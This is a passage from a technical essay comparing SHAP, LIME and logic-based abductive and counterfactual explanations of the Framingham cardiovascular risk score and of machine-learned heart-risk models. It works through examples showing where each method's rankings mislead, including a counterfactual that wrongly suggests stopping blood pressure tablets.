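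Suppose a hospital records systolic and diastolic pressure, which have a correlation of 0.7, but a model uses only systolic pressure. The model's output is the number of standard deviations by which systolic pressure exceeds the average. For a patient two standard deviations above average on both pressures, interventional SHAP assigns 2 to systolic pressure and 0 to diastolic pressure. Under conditional SHAP, learning the diastolic pressure before the systolic pressure raises the model's expected output by 1.4, while learning it after adds nothing. Diastolic pressure therefore gets the average of 1.4 and 0, which is 0.7, and systolic pressure gets the remaining 1.3.

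The conditional result gives credit to an input the model never uses, a possibility Sundararajan and Najmi also point out. It correctly describes how much a reader could infer about the model's output from the diastolic reading, but not how the model calculates that output. For the Framingham chart, conditional SHAP would shift some of the credit for blood pressure to age, because older people tend to have higher blood pressure. The simple formula for additive models would then no longer hold.

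A different weakness of interventional SHAP is that it tests the model on patients who could not exist. It may combine one person's LDL cholesterol with another's total cholesterol, so that the LDL is higher than the total. A flexible model can give strange outputs for such a patient and be just as accurate on real ones, but the strange outputs still affect the SHAP values. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) lists this sensitivity among the known criticisms of SHAP.

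Neither version can determine how much weight the model gives to each of two overlapping inputs. If a model divided our patient's 2.2 points for blood pressure equally between systolic and diastolic pressure, each would get 1.1. In the all-combinations column, blood pressure would then appear to drop from second place to below HDL, total cholesterol and diabetes. Adding up the SHAP values of related inputs before ranking them avoids this error, as long as the values have the same sign.

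Authors don't always state which version of SHAP they used. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with conditional averages but then assume independent inputs to simplify the calculation. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that conditional averages are generally hard to estimate and that some software uses the interventional version by default. According to Günther and colleagues, the standard SHAP package also uses this version. Most SHAP rankings of risk factors are therefore probably interventional, unless the paper specifies otherwise.

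### How LIME differs

LIME is an older method that some cardiovascular studies use instead of SHAP or alongside it. It creates many altered copies of a patient's data, runs the risk model on each, and fits a linear model to the outputs. The fit gives more weight to copies closer to the original data, and a penalty limits the number of features in the linear model. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation.

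The user has to decide what counts as close to the patient. For a man of 72 on the Framingham chart, age gets a coefficient of zero if the altered versions of him are all between 70 and 74, because they all score the same points for age. If they range from 50 to 80, age gets a large coefficient. SHAP has no such neighbourhood, because it compares the patient with everyone in the background data, however different they are from him.

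Lundberg and Lee showed that the two methods are closely linked mathematically. They describe LIME as switching inputs between the patient's value and a replacement value. They say its usual weights have no theoretical basis, so the contributions need not add up to the prediction. They derived the only weights for which the fitted model gives exact Shapley values. With seven inputs, a version that keeps one or six of the patient's values gets ten times the weight of one that keeps three or four. The resulting method, Kernel SHAP, is in effect LIME with these weights and no penalty.

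LIME has the same problem with overlapping inputs as interventional SHAP, because it also normally alters them independently. When LIME and SHAP rank risk factors differently for the same model, the difference may come only from the size of LIME's neighbourhood or the choice of SHAP's background data, so it doesn't prove that either ranking is wrong. Agreement between them is also weaker support than it seems, because both may have tested the model on the same combinations of values that no real patient could have.

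### A zero for the only input that matters

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argued that Shapley values have mathematical properties people may not want in an explanation. Since 2023, Joao Marques-Silva and his co-authors have made a more specific objection, that SHAP is unsound even when the calculation is exact. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), an early statement of this objection, named medicine as a field where the scores could mislead decision-makers. A model with two yes/no inputs is enough to illustrate their objection.

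The model appears in Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva's *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026).

| A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The case to explain has A = 1 and B = 1, and its output is 1. When A is 1, the output is 1 whatever B is, so the output can change only if A changes.

If all four rows are equally likely, the average output is 0.75 with nothing revealed, 1 with A revealed, 1.25 with B revealed and 1 with both revealed. Revealing A first changes the average by +0.25 (from 0.75 to 1), and revealing it after B changes the average by −0.25 (from 1.25 to 1). A's SHAP value is the average of these two changes, which is 0. B adds 0.5 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so its SHAP value is 0.25.

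*The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) gives a whole family of such models, in which A always gets zero and B can get any value except zero. A's zero depends on the background, though. If only a fifth of the reference cases had B = 1, A would get 0.15 and B would get 0.40, so B would still rank first.

The critics test importance using abductive explanations, the smallest sets of input values that guarantee the output. They call an input relevant if it belongs to at least one such set and irrelevant otherwise. In this example, A is relevant and B is not. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant inputs can outrank relevant ones in yes/no models with any number of inputs, and *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) shows that an irrelevant input can get the largest score. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*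 (2024) extends the objection to models with numerical outputs, including smooth ones, where a small change in the inputs can cause only a small change in the output.

Such reversals also occur in models built for other purposes. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, examined a published decision tree for diagnosing meningitis, with nine inputs. For 151 of the 768 possible patients (19.7%), an irrelevant input had a larger score than a relevant one. In five other models built from public datasets, the share ranged from 11.5% to 33.3% of the cases tested. These percentages don't show how many real patients would get a misleading ranking, because the calculations treat every combination of values as equally likely.

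One of the meningitis cases illustrates the disagreement. The tree predicts the disease in a patient over five years old who has no petechiae (pinpoint bleeding under the skin). The patient's age, combined with either the absence of vomiting or a rural home, guarantees this prediction. The absence of petechiae is not needed in any such combination, so it is irrelevant, but its SHAP value is −0.14, about three times the size of the values for vomiting and location. The negative value is correct by SHAP's own measure, since the tree predicts meningitis less often in patients without petechiae. A doctor might well want to know that one of the findings counted against the diagnosis, even though it could not have changed the result.

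### Is it an answer to a different question?

SHAP explains why the output differs from the average. Its defenders can reply that it was never meant to identify which inputs guarantee an output. In the two-input example, the output is 0.25 above average, and SHAP attributes that difference to B. An abductive explanation does not use the average.

Huang and Marques-Silva reject this reply. They argue that no reading of the scores would keep people from being misled if a feature that decides the output can score zero while one that plays no part gets the largest score. They also quote earlier advocates of Shapley values, who promised that a feature with no influence on a prediction would get a contribution of zero.

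That promise is ambiguous. B has no influence on the output when A is 1, but changes it by 2 when A is 0. Shapley's rule guarantees a score of zero only to an input that never changes the output in any combination, so the guarantee doesn't cover B. The example is therefore consistent with the mathematical rule, though it breaks the promise as most readers would understand it. The critics are right that reading SHAP values as a list of what decided this case can lead to serious mistakes. But "refutation" is too strong if it means that the scores fail to measure what they are defined to measure.

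The critics, Marques-Silva and colleagues, have since made clear that they object to the choice of v, not to Shapley's rule itself. They propose another v, in which v(S) is 1 if the inputs in S guarantee the output and 0 if they don't. In the two-input example, A then gets 1 and B gets 0. *Shapley Revisited*, by a different group, compares two ways of choosing v for database queries and finds no conceptual reason to consider either a better explanation. That comparison did not include SHAP's average-based v, but it supports the view that the choice has to depend on the question being asked.

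Popularity can't establish SHAP's rigour, as Létoffé and colleagues argue in response to the common defence that the method has proved useful. They quote researchers who acknowledge its limitations but point to its wide use in leading journals and the more than 34,000 citations of the original paper by May 2025. If most users check SHAP rankings only against what they already believe, even thousands of satisfied users add little evidence of rigour. Létoffé and colleagues want researchers to reassess the main conclusions of studies that rely on SHAP.

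### How far the objection reaches risk scores

The cancellation in the two-input example requires an input that can raise or lower the output, depending on the other input. Changing A from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1.5 when B is 0 and lowers it by 0.5 when B is 1. No input in the Framingham score behaves like this. Diabetes adds 3 points whatever a man's other values are. On the percentage scale, the size of the increase varies, as it did for the smoker in his early fifties, but diabetes always raises the predicted risk. If the inputs are independent, a man with diabetes therefore gets a positive SHAP value for it in any background that includes men without the disease.

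Günther and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They write that in an additive model, SHAP values "do exactly what one would like them to do". Each value depends only on its own input, and the difference between two patients' values for age equals the change in output that their age difference would cause. The strongest form of the critics' example therefore doesn't apply to the points on the men's chart.

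A SHAP value of zero can still mislead readers of an additive chart. In the all-combinations background, a man with an HDL of 47 scores 0 points, which is also the average, so his SHAP value for HDL is 0. But an HDL of 60 would lower his total by 2 points. His zero means that his HDL is average, not that HDL doesn't matter to his risk.

The 70-year-old man's SHAP ranking meets the critics' criterion for a misleading ranking. Not smoking is irrelevant to his high-risk category because it is the most favourable value the chart allows, so it cannot help guarantee that result. Diabetes is relevant because it belongs to the set that Bezerra and colleagues found. In the all-combinations background, however, not smoking has a SHAP value of −2 and diabetes only +1.5, so the irrelevant input ranks higher by absolute value. Both values are correct for his points, but it would be a mistake to use them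 to explain his category, which depends only on whether the total reaches a threshold.

The same difference probably explains much of the disagreement Létoffé and colleagues found between SHAP rankings and rankings from their corrected scores. They measured agreement on a scale from 0 to 1, giving the most weight to the top three inputs. Their tests included two logistic regression models, which are additive until a final step converts the total to a probability. Average agreement for these models was only 0.31 to 0.53. Létoffé and colleagues treat such results as evidence that SHAP is of poor quality. For models this simple, it is more likely that the two methods mostly measured different things correctly.

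The objection is stronger for machine-learned models, which can contain the kind of reversal that the Framingham score lacks. Günther and colleagues trained models to detect heart disease and found a patient for whom a plot of SHAP values appeared to show risk rising with age, as a cardiologist would expect. When they changed only this patient's age and ran the model again, the predicted risk fell. The plot was misleading because the SHAP values of other inputs, such as chest pain during exercise, can also change with age.

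They propose giving doctors the results of this check along with the SHAP values. The provider takes the 50 patients most similar to the one being assessed, varies one input at a time and shows the range of changes in the model's output. The doctor can read the SHAP plot in the intuitive way only if the range is narrow, which means that the model is nearly additive for patients like this one. The check needs access to the model but no new patient data, and a study that reports a SHAP ranking of risk factors could include it with little extra work.

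## Logical explanations of the Framingham score

SHAP values depend on the choice of background population. Bezerra and colleagues avoid this choice by translating the Framingham chart into logic and finding which of a patient's values are enough to prove the risk category. They did this for every possible combination of inputs and concluded that the resulting sets of values, called abductive explanations, reflect clinical knowledge about risk factors. Each abductive explanation is backed by a proof, which SHAP doesn't offer. But a patient can have several equally valid explanations, and the program reports only the one it reaches first, given the order in which it checks the values. That order therefore affects how often each risk factor appears in the explanations overall, and the paper's conclusion is based on these frequencies.

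### From a chart to a proof

Each entry in the chart becomes an if-then rule. For example, one rule for men is that if age is at least 40 and below 45, the age points are 5. Further rules add up the points and convert the total to a percentage and a category. Bezerra and colleagues wrote these rules for Z3, a solver program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetical statements can all be true together. The solver either returns an example in which they are all true or proves that no such example exists.

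To check whether some of a patient's values guarantee high risk, the program gives the solver those values (X), the rules of the chart (G) and the statement that the risk is not high (¬D). The values guarantee high risk if

X ∪ G ∪ {¬D} has no solution

Any solution would be a counterexample, a possible patient who shares these values but is not at high risk.

The chart is small enough to explain every combination of inputs. It has ten age bands, five bands for each cholesterol measure, and two options each for treatment, smoking and diabetes. With five distinct blood pressure bands for men and six for women, this makes 10,000 combinations for men and 12,000 for women. Bezerra and colleagues explained all 22,000 and counted each one once, however rare it is among real patients.

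### Deleting one value at a time

The procedure for finding an abductive explanation comes from *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018). It starts with all of the patient's values, which together guarantee the result, and goes through them one by one. For each value, the solver checks whether the other remaining values still guarantee the result, and the program drops the value if they do. One pass is enough, because a value that was needed when the solver checked it is still needed after the program drops others.

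A reader can do the same check by hand on a points chart by giving every dropped factor its most favourable score and seeing whether the total still reaches the high-risk threshold, which is 15 points for men and 18 for women. If sex is dropped, the total must reach the threshold on both charts.

The table applies this to the 70-year-old man with diabetes from Bezerra and colleagues' paper, who has 26 points. A woman with the same values would have 27. Unless credited to a paper, the totals here and in the rest of this section are calculated from the points that Malachias and colleagues list.

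| Value tested | Lowest total, man | Lowest total, woman | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male sex | 26 | 27 | Drop |
| Age 70 | 12 | 16 | Keep |
| HDL 30 | 22 | 23 | Drop |
| Total cholesterol 283 | 18 | 18 | Drop |
| Systolic pressure 170 | 13 | 10 | Keep |
| No treatment | 18 | 18 | Drop |
| Not smoking | 18 | 18 | Drop |
| Diabetes | 15 | 14 | Keep |

The result is age, systolic pressure and diabetes, the same set that Bezerra and colleagues report.

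If the order is reversed, the program tests diabetes first and drops it, because the total without it is at least 23. It also drops smoking and treatment. Without systolic pressure the total can fall to 18, which is still high risk for a man, so the program drops that too. It keeps total cholesterol, because without it the total could fall to 14, and it keeps HDL for the same reason. Age is clearly needed. The program tests sex last and keeps it, because a woman with the same age and cholesterol values could have as few as 15 points, which is below the threshold for women.

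The explanation is now male sex, age, HDL and total cholesterol. It is as correct as the published one and comes from the same patient, chart and procedure, but the two have only age in common.

### Eight valid explanations

This man has eight abductive explanations in all. The table lists them with the lowest total each one allows.

| Explanation | Lowest total, man | Lowest total, woman |
|---|---|---|
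| Age, systolic pressure, diabetes | 18 | 18 |
| Age, systolic pressure, HDL | 19 | 18 |
| Age, systolic pressure, total cholesterol | 19 | 19 |
| Age, systolic pressure, male sex | 15 | – |
| Age, HDL, total cholesterol, diabetes | 21 | 19 |
| Male sex, age, HDL, total cholesterol | 18 | – |
| Male sex, age, HDL, diabetes | 17 | – |
| Male sex, age, total cholesterol, diabetes | 17 | – |

Age is in all eight explanations, and five other factors are in four each. Not smoking and not taking blood pressure tablets are in none, because they are the most favourable values on the chart. If the program tested the values in a random order, it would return each three-value explanation 15% of the time and each four-value one 10% of the time. The published explanation has three values, so a random order would produce a different one 85% of the time.

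Total cholesterol appears in as many of this patient's eight explanations as blood pressure and diabetes do. It is absent from the published one because of the order of testing. Bezerra and colleagues take its absence to show that the factors with the most points are not always the most important, but the other seven explanations undermine that conclusion.

*Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem with a loan application. A bank's rule approves anyone over 20 who is borrowing for education, anyone with a credit score above 700, and anyone with more than 50,000 in the bank. An applicant who meets all three conditions might receive the explanation "age and purpose". She could tell from this that her age and purpose were enough for approval, but not whether her credit score mattered, even though it would have been enough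 alone.

Researchers have known from the start that one output can have several explanations. The 2018 paper by Ignatiev and colleagues includes an example with two inputs, either of which is enough to explain the output. It also gives an algorithm that finds the explanation with the fewest values, although in the worst case the number of solver calls grows exponentially with the number of inputs. *VeriX* (2022), a method for explaining neural networks, suggests that a smaller explanation may be more trustworthy, because checking inputs in an order based on how sensitive the network was to each one gave smaller and more sensible explanations than checking them in a random order. Size alone wouldn't be enough to choose an explanation for this patient, who has four explanations with three values each.

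Choosing a good order is also hard. *FAME* (2026) points out that it requires knowing which inputs are important, which is what the explanation is supposed to reveal. A researcher could put the factors that clinicians consider most important at the end, where they are more likely to be kept in the explanation. The explanations would then seem to agree more with clinical knowledge, but only because of the order the researcher chose.

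In *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, a later paper by three of the same researchers, Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026) point out that an abductive explanation guarantees the risk category but not the distance from the threshold. This man's risk is above 30%, but his published explanation guarantees only 18 points. That score corresponds to a risk above 30% for a man but 21.6% for a woman, which is just inside the high-risk category. Adding his sex to the explanation as a fourth value would guarantee a risk above 30%. Chagas and colleagues propose letting users set the minimum margin that an explanation must guarantee. In their tests on boosted trees, a type of machine-learning model that adds up many small decision trees, ordinary explanations often guaranteed much lower confidence than the model assigned to the case being explained. Explanations that guaranteed more were only slightly longer.

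### What the frequencies measure

Bezerra and colleagues counted how often each factor appeared in the 22,000 abductive explanations. They did the same for the counterfactual explanations, which give changes that would move each of the roughly 19,050 combinations at moderate or high risk to a lower category.

| Factor | In abductive explanations | In counterfactual explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 98.2% | 0% |
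| Systolic pressure | 92.4% | 43.7% |
| Smoking | 71.2% | 12.9% |
| HDL cholesterol | 66.3% | 26.2% |
| Total cholesterol | 59.5% | 42.1% |
| Treatment for blood pressure | 51.2% | 31.3% |
| Male sex | 29.9% | 0% |
| Diabetes | not listed | not listed |

Diabetes is missing from both of the paper's frequency tables, although it is an input to the score and part of the paper's worked example. Its frequency can be estimated from the average number of factors per explanation, which the paper also reports. The average abductive explanation contains 5.44 factors, and the listed factors account for 4.69 of them. The remaining 0.75 must be diabetes, so diabetes is probably in about 75% of the explanations. That would make it the third most frequent factor, ahead of smoking. The same calculation puts diabetes in about 21% of the counterfactuals.

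The paper doesn't state the order of testing, but the program almost certainly tested sex first. Age is missing from 407 of the 22,000 explanations. By a count from the chart, age would be missing from exactly 407 if the program tested sex first and age second (with 140–149 representing the merged band in the men's points), and from 540 if it tested age first.

This matters most for sex. The program tests sex first, so it keeps sex only if changing it alone could change the category. The 29.9% for sex is therefore the share of combinations in which a man and a woman with otherwise identical values fall into different categories. In the worked example, sex is in half of the valid explanations, but a program that tests it first never reports it.

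The order in which the program tests risk factors probably raised the figure for diabetes. If the program has dropped the patient's sex but not blood pressure, it keeps whichever of HDL, total cholesterol and diabetes it tests last. Since diabetes is in the published explanation, the program must have tested it after both cholesterol measures. This order may account for some of the gap between diabetes (about 75%) and total cholesterol (59.5%), but the published figures don't show how much.

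A factor can be in an explanation without having raised the patient's risk, so even a frequency unaffected by order would need careful reading. For example, a man of 32 who smokes, has diabetes and has an untreated systolic pressure of 145, with both cholesterol measures in the bands that score zero, has 9 points and a moderate risk. None of these points come from his age, but his age must still be in every explanation of his category, because a man of 75 with the same values would have 24 points and be at high risk. The table counts him among the patients whose age helps to explain their category, although his age explains why his risk isn't higher.

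Every explanation of a moderate risk must also include age, because age can change the total by more points than the category spans. The moderate category runs from 8 to 14 points for men, and age can change their total by up to 15. For women, it runs from 10 to 17 points, and age can change the total by up to 12. Explanations of moderate risk also have to rule out both a lower and a higher category, which is partly why 78% of all the explanations contain five or more of the eight values. Only 4% are as short as the one for the 70-year-old man.

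### Testing the claim about clinical knowledge

Bezerra and colleagues claim to reflect the "established clinical hierarchy", but they don't say which hierarchy they mean, and they neither cite a published ranking nor measure agreement with one. Without a reference ranking, readers can't tell what result would have counted as disagreement.

The frequencies agree fairly well with the cohort research on the top factors. Age and blood pressure come first and second, as they should on almost any measure. Smoking and diabetes come ahead of cholesterol, which roughly matches the order by gain in C-index in the American cohorts that Pencina and colleagues analysed, but not the order by attributable fraction in those cohorts, where cholesterol comes second among the modifiable factors. An author who hasn't chosen a measure in advance could claim agreement with whichever one fits.

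The paper also describes its results inconsistently. It says the abductive explanations highlight "core drivers such as age and sex", but sex is the least frequent of the seven listed factors, at 30%, and the paper itself contrasts this figure with the higher ones for modifiable factors. If clinicians consider sex a core driver, the table is evidence against the claimed agreement, although the order of testing weakens that evidence too.

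The agreement about the top factors is also partly circular, because D'Agostino and colleagues built the Framingham score from established risk factors. Age can add more points than any other factor, and blood pressure has the next widest range, so a correct explanation method will often find both. If a typing error swapped the points for age and HDL, the program would put HDL in nearly every explanation, and its proofs would be just as valid. Agreement between the explanations and clinical knowledge is therefore mainly evidence about the chart, which researchers had already tested on patients.

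Bezerra and colleagues have shown that a solver can produce explanations of the whole chart with a formal guarantee. Their conclusion leaves "testing the explainer on real-world datasets and evaluating its effectiveness through expert assessment" to future work. A comparison with clinicians' rankings would need at least the expert assessment, so the paper claims a result that they have not yet tested.

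### Counting all the explanations

An obvious remedy is to find every valid explanation instead of one. Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2023), in *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation*, define a factor's formal feature attribution as

number of valid explanations that contain the factor / number of valid explanations

The result doesn't depend on the order of testing, and a patient can understand it as the percentage of explanations that use the factor. For the 70-year-old man, age gets 1 and the other five relevant factors get 0.5 each. Not smoking and not taking tablets get 0, but their SHAP values were negative in most of the backgrounds considered earlier.

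Yu and colleagues also propose a version that gives factors more credit for appearing in short explanations, since each factor in a set of two arguably matters more than each factor in a set of ten. The factors in each explanation share one unit of credit equally, and a factor's score is its average share. Age scores 0.29, blood pressure 0.17, and the other four factors 0.14 each.

Working independently at the same time, Biradar and colleagues derived both measures from the theory of voting power, which measures how much influence each voter has when groups of voters can win together. A set of values that guarantees the result corresponds to a winning group. They add a third measure, the responsibility index, which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest explanation that contains the factor. For each of this man's six relevant factors, that explanation has three values, so all six get 0.33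 and the index can't rank them.

They also tested whether these measures could expose a model built to hide its reliance on race when scoring criminal defendants in Florida. The model used only race for realistic records but switched to harmless features for unrealistic combinations of values. SHAP, which tests many unrealistic combinations, ranked race first for only 41.6% of the defendants in the test data, while formal feature attribution ranked it first for 86.7%. In a similar experiment designed to fool LIME, LIME never ranked race among the top three features when the model had two harmless features to switch to. This is good evidence that formal feature attribution is faithful to the model, and it doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of whether the explanations look right.

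The measures also have weaknesses. *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (Létoffé, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a case with three valid explanations. One contains only feature 1, and the other two contain five features each, four of which they share. Formal feature attribution gives feature 1 a score of 1/3 and each of the four shared features 2/3, although feature 1 alone is enough to explain the prediction. In another of the paper's examples, the responsibility index ranks a feature found in one explanation above a feature found in ten, because the one explanation is slightly shorter.

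They propose scoring a set of values only by whether it guarantees the result, as in the corrected version of Shapley's rule described earlier. If the values are revealed one at a time, a factor's score is the share of all possible orders in which revealing that factor completes the guarantee. For this man, age scores 0.57, blood pressure 0.17 and the other four factors 0.07 each.

*Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva, 2025) proposes a newer score that gives a very different answer. Its starting point is that a yes/no test of sufficiency is too coarse, because two sets of values may both fail to guarantee a result even though one rules out many more counterexamples than the other. The new score is therefore based on contrastive explanations, which are minimal sets of values that could change the result if they all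 changed. This man has eight of these as well. Changing his age alone could be enough. So could changing his sex, HDL, total cholesterol and diabetes together, or his blood pressure along with any two of those four.

The simplest version of the score gives each contrastive explanation the same weight and divides it among the factors in that explanation. Age is in only one of the eight, so it gets 0.13. Blood pressure is in six and gets 0.25, and the other four factors get 0.16 each. Age therefore ranks last, although it is in every abductive explanation. It still ranks last if each contrastive explanation is weighted by the number of counterexamples on the chart that it covers, as proposed for the full version.

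| Factor | Formal attribution | Weighted by size | Responsibility | Shapley's rule on guarantees | Contrastive score, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Systolic pressure | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| HDL, total cholesterol, diabetes, male sex (each) | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| No treatment, not smoking | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All five columns come from applying exact logic to the same patient and the same chart. Age ranks first in three columns, joint first in one and last among the relevant factors in one. HDL, total cholesterol, diabetes and sex tie in every column because they are interchangeable in his explanations. Counting all the explanations removes the dependence on order but does not produce a single ranking, so someone still has to decide which measure of importance to compare with clinical knowledge.

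Counting is a serious obstacle for larger models. Yu, Farr and colleagues (2023) prove in *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution* that calculating formal feature attribution is #P-hard, so an efficient exact method is unlikely to exist. They offer an algorithm whose estimate improves the longer it runs. The Framingham chart is small enough to avoid this problem. Its eight values have only 256 subsets, so checking every subset for all 22,000 combinations would take about 5.6 million simple additions and comparisons, which an ordinary computer can do quickly. The frequencies could then be recalculated without any effect of order.

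### Changes that would lower the category

To find a counterfactual, Bezerra and colleagues' program fixes the patient's age and sex and sets a lower risk category as the target. It then adds the patient's other values one at a time, keeping each value if the solver can still reach the target and otherwise listing it as a factor to change. The list doesn't include how much each factor must change, and the paper leaves calculating specific values to future work.

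More than 80% of the counterfactuals include only one or two factors. Bezerra and colleagues see this as useful guidance and write that the counterfactuals highlight the factors clinicians target for intervention. But the list depends on order here too, and it includes some entries that a doctor could not recommend.

Diabetes is one of them. The counterfactuals contain up to six factors, and the score has only six inputs besides age and sex, so the program must have treated diabetes as something a patient can change. For the 70-year-old man, it could return changes to blood pressure, total cholesterol and diabetes instead of the changes to blood pressure and both cholesterol measures described earlier.

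Some patients have no counterfactual. A man of 67 has 12 points for age, and the best cholesterol and blood pressure values bring him down to 8, which is still moderate risk. No man of 65 or over can reach the low-risk category. The chart contains 160 combinations for men in this age group at moderate risk. These make up 0.84% of the combinations that Bezerra and colleagues tried to improve, and 0.84% of the counterfactuals in their results contain all six changeable factors.

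The match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. When the target is impossible, the solver rejects every value the program tries to keep, so all six end up on the list. A doctor would conclude from this that changing all six would lower the man's category, but it wouldn't. These 160 explanations are unfaithful to the chart, even though the logic behind them is exact. The program could avoid this by first checking whether the target is reachable.

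The two points that men get for taking blood pressure tablets cause a more dangerous problem. For example, a 62-year-old man who doesn't smoke or have diabetes might have an HDL of 47, a total cholesterol of 220, and a systolic pressure of 134 controlled by tablets. He would get 11 points for age, 2 for total cholesterol and 3 for treated blood pressure. His total of 16 points would give him a risk of 25.3%, which is high.

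Suppose the program tries to keep his values in the order HDL, total cholesterol, systolic pressure, treatment. It can keep the first three, because an untreated man with those values has 14 points. It can't also keep the treatment, so the only change in the counterfactual is that he stops taking the tablets. On the chart, his risk would fall to 18.4%, which is in the moderate category.

The explanation is faithful to the chart, but it holds only if his pressure would stay at 134 without the tablets. If it rose to 140, he would have 15 points and be at high risk again. At 160, he would be back to 16 points. Stopping the tablets because of this explanation could seriously harm him.

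Lowering his total cholesterol below 160, raising his HDL to 60, or bringing his treated blood pressure below 120 would also be enough to move him out of the high-risk category. A doctor might reasonably discuss any of these changes, but the program would return one of them only if it used a different order when trying to keep each of his values fixed.

Treatment appears in 31.3% of the counterfactuals (5,958). Taking blood pressure tablets never lowers the score on either chart, so apart from the 160 impossible cases, all of these counterfactuals must be for people already taking them. That makes about 5,800 of the 11,000 combinations with treatment, more than half. Some of these counterfactuals also include systolic pressure, so the implied goal is a lower pressure without tablets, which may be reasonable for a patient who can achieve it through diet or exercise. Smoking appears in only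 12.9% of the counterfactuals, although half of the combinations are for smokers. Stopping blood pressure treatment therefore appears more than twice as often as giving up smoking, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the results match clinical practice.

This is easy to fix in the logical approach because Ignatiev and colleagues designed their method so that users can add constraints. One rule could prevent the program from changing treatment from yes to no, and another could do the same for diabetes. The counterfactuals would then agree better with clinical practice because the researchers had built in rules that came from clinical knowledge and not from the chart.

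## Rankings from models trained on patient data

The Framingham score has seven inputs, and its developers knew what each one did. A model trained on medical records can have hundreds, and nobody knows beforehand which ones it will depend on. Agreement with cohort research would therefore be more informative for such a model than for a points chart. Nearly all the studies rank inputs by average absolute SHAP value. Age ranks at or near the top in most of them, but medicines, test counts and scan measurements also rank high, partly because of how doctors treat and test their patients.

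### What the studies report

The largest of the five studies compared here, *Quantifying the Predictive Power of Social Determinants of Health in Cardiovascular Disease* (Muizelaar, Haas and colleagues, 2026), linked Dutch family doctors' records to national data on income, benefits and households. The data had over 58,000 entries but fewer patients, because a patient could be entered again with each new risk diagnosis. *Opportunistic assessment of ischemic heart disease risk using abdominopelvic computed tomography* (Zambrano Chaves, Wentland and colleagues, 2023) followed people in the United States who had had an abdominal CT scan in Stanford's emergency department. One model predicts the risk of ischemic heart disease over the next year and another over the next five years. The versions in the table use 422 features from medical records and leave out the scans.

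*Real-World Pharmacotherapy-Driven Cardiovascular Risk Prediction Using Interpretable Machine Learning* (Moshawih, Gharaibeh and colleagues, 2026) uses Jordan's national health records. Its abstract refers to about 600,000 people, but the researchers trained and tested the final model on only 4,672, half of whom developed cardiovascular disease. *Development of an explainable machine learning model for 3-year cardiovascular risk prediction* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses data from 584 hospital patients with newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes. The fifth study, *Risk prediction for cardiovascular related diseases using PRS and EHR*, combines genetic scores with clinical data from the Framingham Heart Study.

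For a yes/no outcome, researchers usually call the C-index the AUC. All the models with an AUC in the table are boosted trees.

| Study | Data | Outcome | AUC | Leading factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muizelaar and colleagues | Over 58,000 entries, Dutch records | Cardiovascular disease or type 2 diabetes within 5 years | 0.738 | Biomedical factors, with income and benefits also near the top |
| Zambrano Chaves and colleagues, 5-year model | 1,747 CT examinations | Diagnosis of ischaemic heart disease | 0.76 | Age first; male sex, hypertension, glucose and kidney failure in the top ten |
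| Zambrano Chaves and colleagues, 1-year model | 8,139 CT examinations | Diagnosis of ischaemic heart disease | 0.80 | Top ten also includes number of glucose tests, diuretics, symptoms and body-mass index |
| Moshawih and colleagues | 4,672 Jordanian patients | First cardiovascular disease within a 5-year window | 0.844 | Lipid-lowering drugs, variability of systolic pressure, age, sex |
| Jiang and colleagues | 584 patients with new diabetes | Cardiovascular disease within 3 years | 0.772 | Only six inputs: hypertension, age, a triglyceride–glucose index and three ultrasound measures of the neck arteries |
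| *Risk prediction for cardiovascular related diseases using PRS and EHR* | Framingham participants | Six related diseases, each with its own best model | Varies | Age first for four diseases, second for diabetes and coronary disease |

Age also ranks first in *Incremental predictive value of CMR phenotyping for major adverse cardiovascular events*, which used heart scans of UK Biobank volunteers. This ranking is consistent with the cohort research.

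Blood pressure also ranks high, but seldom as a plain systolic reading. It appears as a diagnosis of hypertension in the Chinese study and as the variability of repeated readings in the Jordanian one. In the UK Biobank study, the factors next to age are the mass of the heart's main pumping chamber and the thickness of its walls, both of which increase after years of high blood pressure. Because the importance of blood pressure is split among such inputs, it can matter more overall than any one of their ranks suggests. Plaque in the neck arteries, an input in the Chinese study, is an early stage of the disease itself, and including it can likewise reduce the importance assigned to the cholesterol and blood pressure that helped cause it.

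Cohort research also supports the high ranks for income and benefits, which may surprise a cardiologist. Low income ranked third by attributable fraction in the UK Biobank study by Tian and colleagues. In the Dutch data, the social factors reach an AUC of 0.691 without the biomedical ones, but adding them to the biomedical factors raises the AUC only from 0.728 to 0.738. The two groups of factors overlap heavily, as age and blood pressure do in the American cohorts.

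Some risk factors are missing from the rankings for simple reasons. Every patient in the Chinese study had diabetes, so diabetes could not help distinguish between them. The Jordanian model does not include smoking, body-mass index or cholesterol because the records were too incomplete.

### Medicines and tests among the risk factors

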